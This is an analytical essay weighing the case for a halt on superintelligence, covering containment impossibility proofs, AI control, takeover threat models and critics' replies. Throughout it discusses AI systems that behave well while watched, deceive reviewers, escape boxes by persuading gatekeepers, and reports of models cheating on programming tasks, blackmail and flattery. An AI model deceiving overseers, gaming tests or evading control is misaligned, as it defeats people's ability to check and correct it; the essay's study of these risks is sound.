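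Suppose a developer has five safeguards, any one of which would prevent disaster, and each fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. If there is also a 20% chance of a common cause that defeats all five, the chance of total failure rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.0024), or about 20%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower this to about 10%, so nearly all the reduction in risk comes from working on the common cause.

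Yudkowsky and Soares think the universal objections describe common causes of this kind. A system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever it could not win a confrontation. It would then pass the behavioural tests, satisfy its human raters, and give an AI monitor trained on its conduct nothing to report. A developer who measured the five safeguards on weaker systems would see them fail independently, at 30% each, and would calculate a risk of 0.24%. The measurements would be accurate, but the true risk would be more than 80 times higher. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to a takeover and would need only one to work, so it could look for a path through the gaps in the safeguards.

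Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with alchemy in the book's online supplement, on the page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked, because the alchemists all lacked the same necessary knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that while AI is at the alchemy stage, the fact that AI companies have half a dozen plans for survival is no reason to think that at least one has a chance.

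The arithmetic shows what follows from a common cause, but the 20% is invented, as any other figure would be at present. Alchemy is also a convenient example. People protected themselves against smallpox by inoculation long before anyone knew what a virus was. But they learned that inoculation worked by trying it on many people and seeing who lived, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will be able to do this with superintelligence.

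Soares accepts that having many plans would help if they were really different. He wrote that if a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated" research agendas each seemed as doubtful to him as Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were good. If each had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 87%, though someone would still have to recognise which one worked.

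### Learning from weaker systems

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the supplement, argues that no experiment developers run before an AI is able to take over can fully test their methods for the conditions that come after. Developers who hope to find the common causes by studying systems too weak to do much harm would therefore still have the first critical try ahead of them.

MIRI compares judging an AI by its behaviour in training to choosing someone to hand great power to. If you give a candidate power in a board game while they know you are watching, you learn nothing about whether they would abuse real power. MIRI grants that a good enough theory could connect an AI's behaviour in training to its behaviour once it has a real chance to take over, but thinks nobody is close to such a theory.

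Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't rely on warning signs, because measurements are of little use to people who have no theory of what they mean. The supplement gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that these would reveal any problem in time. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

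The story supports that conclusion less well than it first appears. OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring would not give enough notice, and the company fired him. Outside experts also wrote to warn OceanGate, so people did understand the danger, and the company ignored them. This is good evidence that a company under commercial pressure may disregard warnings, which is a reason to want a regulator, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could interpret warnings from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this difference, and say the situation with AI is worse because its engineers could not reliably explain a failure even afterwards.

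*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* also criticizes the book for assuming a sharp threshold between before and after without arguing for it.

### Having AI do the alignment research

The warning covers only "anything like current techniques", so it would no longer apply if AI systems helped to invent better techniques before anyone built a superintelligence. OpenAI's superalignment team worked on a version of this idea until the company disbanded the team in 2024, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic has made the idea central to its strategy. They discuss it in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also part of the supplement.

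Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment work to require a deep understanding of intelligence, a subject on which human scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years. An AI able to do this work would be clever enough to deceive the people using it, and they would have to check its proposals without knowing the answer themselves. Whenever they found a flaw, they could ask the AI to try again, until it produced something too complicated for them to fault. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this removes only the flaws people can see.

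How much harm the reviewers' mistakes do depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, of which ten are sound, and the reviewers accept every sound one and catch 95% of the bad ones. About 50 bad proposals get through, so only one accepted proposal in six is sound. If half of the original proposals had been sound, about 95% of the accepted ones would be too. These figures assume that the AI's mistakes are honest. An AI trying to mislead its reviewers would aim for the kinds of flaws they miss.

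Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case against handing the alignment problem to an AI that nobody has reason to trust, but a weaker one against using a trustworthy, modestly capable AI to help align a slightly more capable one. They reply that even human experts with years to think, and nobody trying to fool them, have not been good at telling sound alignment plans from unsound ones. Many researchers disagree about how far working in small steps could overcome this difficulty.

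### When solving problems makes things worse

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that alignment research might bring the danger closer. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, so they are unlikely to release a system while it remains unsolved. They may well release a system with an illegible problem, because they don't know the problem is there. Solving the legible problems therefore removes the reason for delay and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

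Suppose a company won't release its system until researchers solve a visible problem, and a hidden problem will take six years to solve. If the visible problem takes eight years, researchers will have solved the hidden one before release. If extra funding lets them solve the visible problem in three years, the company will release the system with the hidden problem unsolved. Dai's candidates for hidden problems, listed in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, include the possibility that AI systems will coordinate so well that wealth and power become highly concentrated, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before anyone relies on it for safety research.

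Dai anticipates a reply, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people can solve some hidden problems only after learning from the visible ones. He answers that there may be still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter under the post doubted that leaders hold back even when they can see a problem. About a week after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

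If the commenter is right, Dai's argument is much weaker, because visible problems weren't delaying anyone and solving them does little to hasten release. But then nobody can count on companies to stop voluntarily, which is an argument for a halt imposed by law. Dai concluded in the post that researchers should give the highest priority to making hidden problems visible, and he did not call for a halt.

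### What would end the halt

MIRI wants no one to try building superintelligence until there is a way to make it alignable and scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin* is "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful and useful AI would not kill literally everyone.

The supplement gives some idea of what would count as justifiable cause. In a mature science of AI, researchers would have theories about exactly what changes in a system as it becomes a little smarter, and would test rival theories against detailed observations. They would know which parts of the system's thinking to monitor and what each signal meant. These requirements are demanding, but people could meet them, and check that they had, using systems too weak to be dangerous.

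A halt would not remove the first critical try. MIRI says that even a good theory can be truly tested only once, on a system much smarter than people that sees a genuine chance to take over. So even if a halt ended exactly as MIRI wishes, building superintelligence would still be a gamble, though people would have better reasons to expect it to succeed.

The requirement for scientific agreement is harder to apply, because if the field can't tell good plans from bad ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, its agreement that a plan is safe would be weak evidence. They must mean agreement in a much improved field, and governments would need a way to tell that it had improved. Dai's argument raises a similar difficulty, because experts could agree that they had solved every problem on their list when the list was incomplete.

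Writing in Persuasion in 2026, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called for an international prohibition because there is "no technical solution in sight". He added that even if one scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. On this view, even after somebody solved alignment, governments would have to make every developer use the solution before they could safely lift a prohibition.

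### How likely the objections need to be

The argument depends most on the premise that what people learn from weaker systems won't apply well enough to the first system able to take over. If it did, developers could correct wrong goals by trial and error, as they correct other faults. Their tests would expose a common cause of failure before it could kill anyone, and they could try an AI researcher's ideas on a small scale before relying on them. Alignment might still be difficult, but the case for a worldwide halt would be much weaker.

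Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise mainly with analogies and reasoning about what a clever system would do. Nobody has such a system to observe, so their opponents also lack direct evidence. One commenter on MIRI's essay thought its overall view relied on very fast progress, and that three years with AI near the human level would make the chance of a takeover much more complicated to analyse. The commenter would have been less critical if MIRI had claimed only that AI seems extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain.

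The modest claim may be enough. Score an aligned superintelligence as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, as before, and suppose that building now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Building now then scores 0.70. Suppose a twenty-year halt would cut the risk to 10%, and that the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit, for instance in lives that a superintelligence could have saved. Waiting scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the halt is the better choice at a third of the risk that MIRI's leaders estimate. (This assumes that the halt holds and that nobody builds in secret.)

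If twenty years of research cut the risk only from 30% to 25%, waiting would score 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68, slightly less than the 0.70 for building now. At a 90% risk, almost any improvement justifies the wait. For example, cutting the risk to 85% raises the score from 0.10 to 0.135. So a halt can be justified even if the objections are only fairly likely to hold, but the lower the initial risk, the more the research has to reduce it.

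MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify a working solution, because too few people can recognise one and many others have strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. A halt would not by itself produce people better able to judge those proposals. In 2022 Soares guessed that the research directions he favoured among MIRI's associates would need a century at the previous decade's pace, though he thought fifty researchers might do better than the three to six then at work. His estimate supports a halt during which many more people work on the central problem, or one that lasts until human enhancement produces better researchers, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. It gives much less support to a halt during which the field continues as it is.

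## The case that superintelligence can never be made safe

MIRI wants a halt that ends once somebody can align a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no method can ever do this. If he is right, the halt would be permanent. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a known class of unsolvable problems before they try to solve it. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that anyone can control a superintelligence.

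Yampolskiy also quotes an early warning from Yudkowsky against giving up too soon. Yudkowsky argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach that people will ever think of, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". He noticed that people use "impossible" both for things that have been mathematically proven impossible and for "I can't see any way to do that", and admitted that he had only ever meant the second. Yampolskiy accepts the warning and tries to prove that safe AI is impossible.

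### Four kinds of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, Yampolskiy (2022) imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise.

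Explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, foolish and malicious orders. Yampolskiy also argues that such control is logically impossible. If someone orders a system to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so no system can follow every order.

Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. Yampolskiy mainly criticizes an old proposal of Yudkowsky's that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He argues that an AI serving this idealized humanity would impose values on living people that they might find repugnant. The idealized humans might even decide that having children is wrong, and so cause extinction. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and in his view they trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

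The disobedience paradox doesn't show that AI is uncontrollable. A waiter can't follow an order to disobey either, yet restaurants still have some control over their waiters. The argument about delegation is better, since people who hand over every decision are not in control. But giving up control can make people safer, as it does for airline passengers, who would be in much more danger if they flew the plane themselves. Yampolskiy grants that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence, and that a system somewhere in the middle could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

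He shows, then, that nobody can be certain of having both complete control and complete safety. His case for a ban also depends on his claim that, where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That claim makes most sense if the risk never goes away. A superintelligence with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63% chance of causing one within a thousand years. But if the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would always stay below 2%. Whether the risk would fall like this depends on engineering and institutions, and no theorem settles it.

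Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from many other fields, but several of them rule out only perfect performance, not adequate performance. One, from control theory, concerns regulators that detect a disturbance only through the error they are supposed to prevent. A thermostat responds to a cooling room only after the temperature has dropped, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant, but it still works well enough to heat a home.

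### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove a narrower claim in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, using a result of Alan Turing's. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

It can be hard to tell whether a program is dangerous. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers above two and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows for certain whether the program would stop. If the program had a final line that launched a missile, knowing whether it was dangerous would require settling a problem that has been open since the eighteenth century. The proof adds a harmful action to the end of every computation in the same way.

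1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any computation you like. Write a new program that carries out the computation and, if the computation finishes, does something harmful.
3. The computation cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation. So the new program does harm if the computation finishes, and does no harm if it runs for ever.
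4. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict on harm also tells you whether the computation finishes.
5. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem for every computation. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

Watching the program run in a sealed simulation doesn't help, because even if it has done nothing harmful after a year, it might still do harm the next day.

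This result covers programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. They conclude that no algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such a machine act.

Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs do a certain thing, such as harm people or print the letter X, and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program whether it does. The theorem covers only behaviour, not features of a program's text such as the number of lines. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, since being superintelligent is also a property of a program's behaviour. But so is working correctly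 as a calculator, and people can still be confident that a particular calculator works, because the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program.

### What the proof leaves open

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably.

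One of the paper's own examples supports CSER. In a preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) mentioned about 40 very simple machines that people believed would run for ever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration finished proving it for all of them. Turing's result still holds, but it never ruled out settling these particular cases.

Formal verification does the same for useful software. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so. In 2009 researchers in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

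Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. CSER is right that a general AI doesn't have to run every program. Its answer is weaker for an AI that writes and runs new code as it works, because the designers would then have to verify the code it might write as well as their own.

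The proof also holds a checker to a stricter standard than safety requires. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A more cautious checker could allow only programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs but never allow a harmful one, and neither Turing's result nor Rice's rules it out. The real worry is that no program it allowed may be capable enough to count as a superintelligence, and the halting problem doesn't settle whether that is true.

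Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. In the preprint, they add that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that a superintelligence would justify the same practical confidence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it depends on how such a system might behave, which Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about.

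### Building from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary finished AI is aligned. They argue that developers should instead build systems from parts already proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

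A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a single pass through it always finishes, and in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues would instead add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system can't release anything the judge would reject, regardless of how the network works inside.

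This guarantee no longer holds when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent that plans, acts and reacts to the results. The loop might never end, so the judge might never receive a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to include a mechanism that forces it to stop, such as a step counter or a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward. They say this only makes it possible to check alignment. An agent could still do harm before it stops, for example by releasing a virus.

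Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, describes a further difficulty with systems that design their own successors. In the example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the result will be good. It can't foresee everything a more powerful Deep Thought 2.0 would do, so before building it, it has to prove that the successor's proofs will be reliable. If the successor reasons by the same rules, this amounts to proving those rules sound from within, which Löb's theorem shows a consistent system cannot in general do. Haider concludes that assurances about such systems can only be probabilistic, and recommends managing the risk through monitoring, human oversight and other means rather than giving up on AI.

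### Whether anyone can define harm

Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already expressed human values as a function a computer can calculate, and they admit that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. Their reply to the impossibility proof needs an actual definition. The proof also assumes a definition of harm, but this doesn't weaken it, because if no checker can succeed even with a perfect definition, a vague one won't help.

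Haider doubts that a complete moral code exists, because moral judgement depends on context in ways that no set of rules captures. For example, a utilitarian might want a self-driving car to swerve into a barrier, endangering its passengers, to avoid a group of pedestrians, while someone who thinks the car owes its passengers protection might not. But people who disagree about the car can still agree that killing everyone is harm, so a safety rule might not need a complete moral code.

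Even the simple rule is hard to apply, because a judge sees an output, perhaps a long string of DNA letters, and any harm comes later. To tell a vaccine from a pathogen, the judge has to predict what the molecule will do inside a body and what people will do with it. The seL4 proof avoids this problem because its specification describes only what happens inside the computer. Developers could train a model to make the predictions, but that model might be wrong in just the cases that matter, like the camera in ARC's diamond vault. This problem is a better reason than the halting problem to doubt that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, although it doesn't prove that nobody can.

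### No possible world

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to avoid these technical questions by arguing from definitions. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do, and anyone who limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction. Rudnick concludes that no possible world contains a superintelligence under human control.

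Rudnick's argument depends on the premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. He mentions an apparent counterexample, a fungus that is far less intelligent than an ant but makes the ants it infects climb, bite down on a leaf and die. He replies that his premise concerns only superintelligences, and compares controlling one to playing chess against AlphaZero, a program that no unaided human can beat. The comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, but the people who build an AI choose its hardware, power supply and first goals.

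Rudnick considers the possibility that developers give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and that the AI keeps the goal because changing it would look bad when judged by that goal. He argues that this would not be "significant" control, because the goal would last only as long as the AI wanted it to, and even a cosmic ray could alter it. But by that standard, nobody has significant control over anything that could malfunction.

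The best objection is that logical impossibility is an extremely strong claim, which fails if there is a single consistent story in which a superintelligence stays in its box. Rudnick cites as evidence that Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI over a text link, twice persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out, and argues that a real superintelligence would "almost certainly" escape as well. Even if that is true, it leaves some possible worlds in which the superintelligence doesn't escape.

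### The evolutionary argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, a long-time organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, expect that even a superintelligence that starts out aligned will eventually kill everyone, through a process they call substrate-needs convergence. A self-sufficient AI would consist of vast numbers of chips, machines, factories and pieces of code, which it would have to repair and replace. These parts would vary a little, and so would their effects on the world. Any variant whose effects happened to get more of its own kind built or maintained would become more common, whether or not the AI intended it.

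Machines and people need different surroundings. Chip-making uses heat and chemicals that would kill a person, and many machines would last longer without oxygen or moisture in the air. Landry and Ellen therefore expect selection among the AI's parts to push the planet slowly towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. The AI could try to prevent this, but it could correct only the effects it could model and detect. They argue that the parts would interact with one another and their surroundings in too many ways for any control system to track, so selection would continue through the effects the system missed.

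However, a system that aimed to keep people alive would not have to trace every cause. It could measure the oxygen in the air and act when the level fell. Selection also needs variations that persist from copy to copy, but computers can copy designs almost perfectly and check each copy against the original. Landry and Ellen can reply that some harms are too slow or too novel for anyone to think of measuring them. The human body gives some support to both sides, since it usually holds back selection among its own cells for decades before a cancer develops, but can't do so for ever. The argument doesn't show how strong the pressure would be compared with an AI's efforts to resist it, and if the process took ten million years, it would be a poor reason for a ban today.

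### Safe systems in unsafe hands

In his April 2025 essay *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if alignment were completely solved. He reasons that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to destroy as well as to build. A superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, and some discoveries might be cheap, simple ways to kill enormous numbers of people. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can monitor. If people had been able to make them from kitchen supplies, cities might not have lasted long. Nielsen also worries that alignment research speeds up these dangerous discoveries by making AI more useful to customers.

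Yampolskiy's argument is strongest against systems that are aligned with whoever is using them. If a million people had such a system and one in 100,000 of them wanted to cause a massacre, ten people would be asking it for help. A system aligned with humanity as a whole would refuse them, but this would prevent massacres only if every developer built it that way and nobody could remove the restriction. In his view, either malicious people can control the AI, or it is secure against them and the rest of us lose the freedom to use it as we see fit.

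The main objection to Nielsen is that the same systems would help defenders, by designing vaccines, detecting new diseases and repairing insecure software. This probably helps more against some threats than others. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes time to manufacture and give to people, and a virus may spread too fast for that. Nobody knows how many cheap routes to mass destruction exist, or whether there are defences against them. If some have no defence, Nielsen's argument would justify banning such systems however much alignment research progressed, unless governments found a way to keep them out of dangerous hands.

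## The criticism that the objections are not decisive

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that today's methods are almost certain to fail, which could be true even if nobody can prove that superintelligence must be uncontrollable. Many who disagree with them are also worried about AI. They agree that each universal objection describes something that could go wrong, but they don't think the objections make disaster nearly certain, and some think it's harmful to claim that they do.

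### Children, companies and enhanced humans

Two of the universal objections apply to children as well as to AI. Parents have to guess at the goals behind a child's behaviour, and many children end up cleverer than the people who raised them. No parent can prove that a child won't grow up to be a murderer, yet hardly anyone concludes that people should stop having children. Founders likewise leave companies to managers they will never meet, and professors train students to surpass them. An objection based on the lack of a guarantee would rule out all of this, so it proves too much.

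Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that people usually adopt the values they are raised with. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. In a point-by-point response on LessWrong, the commentator S.K. replied that this isn't true of some values, such as those about extramarital sex.

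The comparison is sound as far as guarantees go, but it leaves out how much damage one failure can do. About 130 million children are born each year. Suppose each had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming someone who wanted to end the world and could do it alone. There would then be about a 12% chance each year that at least one such child was born. People accept a much higher chance than one in a billion that a child will become violent, because a violent adult can hurt only a limited number of people before others stop him.

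Barnett and colleagues compare AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect a period when AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over, and they think people will be able to find and correct problems during that time. But Microsoft consists of people who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and an AI system that did all its own work would not face that check.

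Their closest comparison is with genetic engineering. If people made each generation smarter than the last, their descendants could eventually defeat everyone else easily. Barnett and colleagues think it would be wrong to say that humanity had only one try at making this safe, since the earlier generations would reveal problems. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. S.K. answers that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts, and that a single one could not kill everybody and rebuild civilisation alone. Each generation would also take about twenty years to grow up. The dispute is over whether an AI would be morally similar to humans.

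People demand much more even of other humans when the power at stake is absolute. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a "god emperor test", which a person passes if they would still leave democratic institutions in charge when given unlimited power. Its author, who finds an AI takeover plausible but far from certain, thinks most humans would fail, including ethical ones, and recalls a kind college friend who said he would kill everyone alive and replace them with a computing material designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

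So the comparison with children is an effective reply to critics who ask for certainty, as Yampolskiy does. It has little force against Yudkowsky, who says he would accept a large risk. It also doesn't justify giving a single successor the power to end everything.

### Whether each generation of AI can align the next

The universal objections are most persuasive when applied to a system that pursues its goals with enormous skill and no limits. Paul Christiano complained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that Yudkowsky's stories usually feature such a system, one that can easily invent nanotechnology and overpower everybody. Christiano thought a system like that might well be fatal if it appeared tomorrow, but he expected weaker systems to change the world first.

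These weaker systems would suggest ideas, find faults in them and propose repairs, and so speed up alignment research. He also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident in claiming that people could not check an AI's contributions, because in almost every field it is much easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. He granted that AI systems might still fail to solve alignment, just as people had.

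*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* develops this into a plan, in two versions, for handing alignment work over to AI. In the first, developers build AI systems as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people alive. They run perhaps 10,000 of these systems at ten times human speed, which would produce more alignment research in a few months than the field has produced so far. The systems then build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, and each successor does the same, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

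The first version needs systems that would pass the god emperor test, which the author admits is a high bar. The second requires less at the start. Developers train agents to follow instructions on machine-learning research that would take a human expert twelve months. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects, and later one that people can trust with work in other fields, such as diplomacy.

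On this view, an agent could train something more capable than itself in two ways. Several 12-month agents could together grade one 24-month agent's work. They could also give it hard forecasting questions about past events, after looking up the answers and hiding them from it. The main argument is that the agents never face a situation very different from their training. To take over, they would have to disobey instructions in the middle of a research task much like the ones they had trained on.

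Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to having AI do the alignment research also applies here. They argue that the work would require a system "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and that nobody could yet trust such a system. The critic replies that thousands of ordinary research agents might together outperform any genius, and asks whether 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

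In the comments, a critic objected that an agent people could trust with a year of research would itself be most of a solution to alignment. The critic pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. In programming, an automatic check can at least show whether the model has altered the tests, but nobody has a similar check for whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or helps it escape oversight. Another commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't see the difference. The commenter asked readers to imagine the same happening with arguments about alignment.

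The author replied that people need to align only the first system in the chain, which would not be much smarter than they are. That makes the first system very important, but the later ones matter too. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives ten handovers is about 60%. At 99.5% each, it is about 95%. The author hopes the odds will improve along the way, because agents that mostly follow instructions would find and repair the faults in their successors. But if those agents had a habit of hiding things, they might do the reverse.

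The author concedes that early agents might already be scheming by the time they can do useful research, but thinks they also might not be. This is enough to undermine near-certainty. To restore it, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that agents able to do a year's research will almost certainly be scheming, and their arguments about far more powerful systems don't establish that.

### Whether any evidence could count against the case

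Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds products for training AI, and their essay begins with the accusation that their work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in rejecting that accusation is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

The critics complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Its chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but in their view almost no research on real systems. They want the theory behind the forecast to also predict something about today's AI, because otherwise nobody could discover that the theory was wrong. They aren't asking for an example of a hostile superintelligence.

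Barnett and colleagues observe that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly conversation is weak evidence of a model's goals, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

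However, people trust the colleague because they have long experience of humans who could have poisoned their co-workers and didn't, and they have no such experience of AI systems that could have taken over but didn't. S.K. similarly argues that no known model could survive without people or seize power, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

Suppose an AI with good goals has a 99% chance of behaving well today, and an AI with bad goals has a 90% chance, because it knows that it would lose. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw good behaviour, should still put the chance of bad goals at about 48%. (The figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever both kinds of AI have good reason to behave.)

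This defence makes it harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to use bad behaviour as evidence. Their online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattery, and they say these are exactly what one would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. S.K. is not reassured by this, given what humans have done to one another. Bad behaviour is somewhat stronger evidence than good behaviour, because it has survived developers' efforts to remove it. But it is evidence that training is unreliable, and is far from being evidence that a more capable system would want everyone dead.

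The charge that the case is unfalsifiable is only partly fair. A mature science of AI would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, but good behaviour by AI systems alone would not. The next few years will therefore probably provide little evidence about whether they are right, and near-certainty is hard to justify when so few observations could have lowered it.

### Conceptual arguments and proof

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the most pessimistic writers about AI mistake a conceptual argument for proof. They reason that a system that learns to achieve many different goals will also learn to seek power, and will eventually take it from humans. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says this argument rests on several hidden assumptions, above all that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He describes real models as psychologically complicated,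 with many humanlike motives that they learn from their training text. He thinks this mixture of motives could also go wrong in strange and dangerous ways, so he doesn't conclude that the models are safe.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reached a similar verdict on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

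On the first question, Kraus noted that the book relies heavily on comparisons. It likens alignment to building space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, and to running nuclear reactors, which can go wrong faster than their operators can react. These comparisons may be misleading for a technology with no clear precedent. The comparison with evolution has the same weakness, because no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and make changes. Barnett and colleagues add that natural selection can alter only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every part of a neural network.

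On the other two questions, Kraus pointed to the book's story about an AI called Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus found these assumptions implausible and listed precautions that could have stopped Sable at several points, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

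A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defended conceptual arguments with an example from arithmetic. The product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139 must end in 0, because one of them is 10, though someone who hasn't worked this out might give each possible last digit an equal chance. Reasoning can therefore settle a question that seemed open. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had found reasoning about AI that is less clear and concise than this but also hard to forget once you have seen it.

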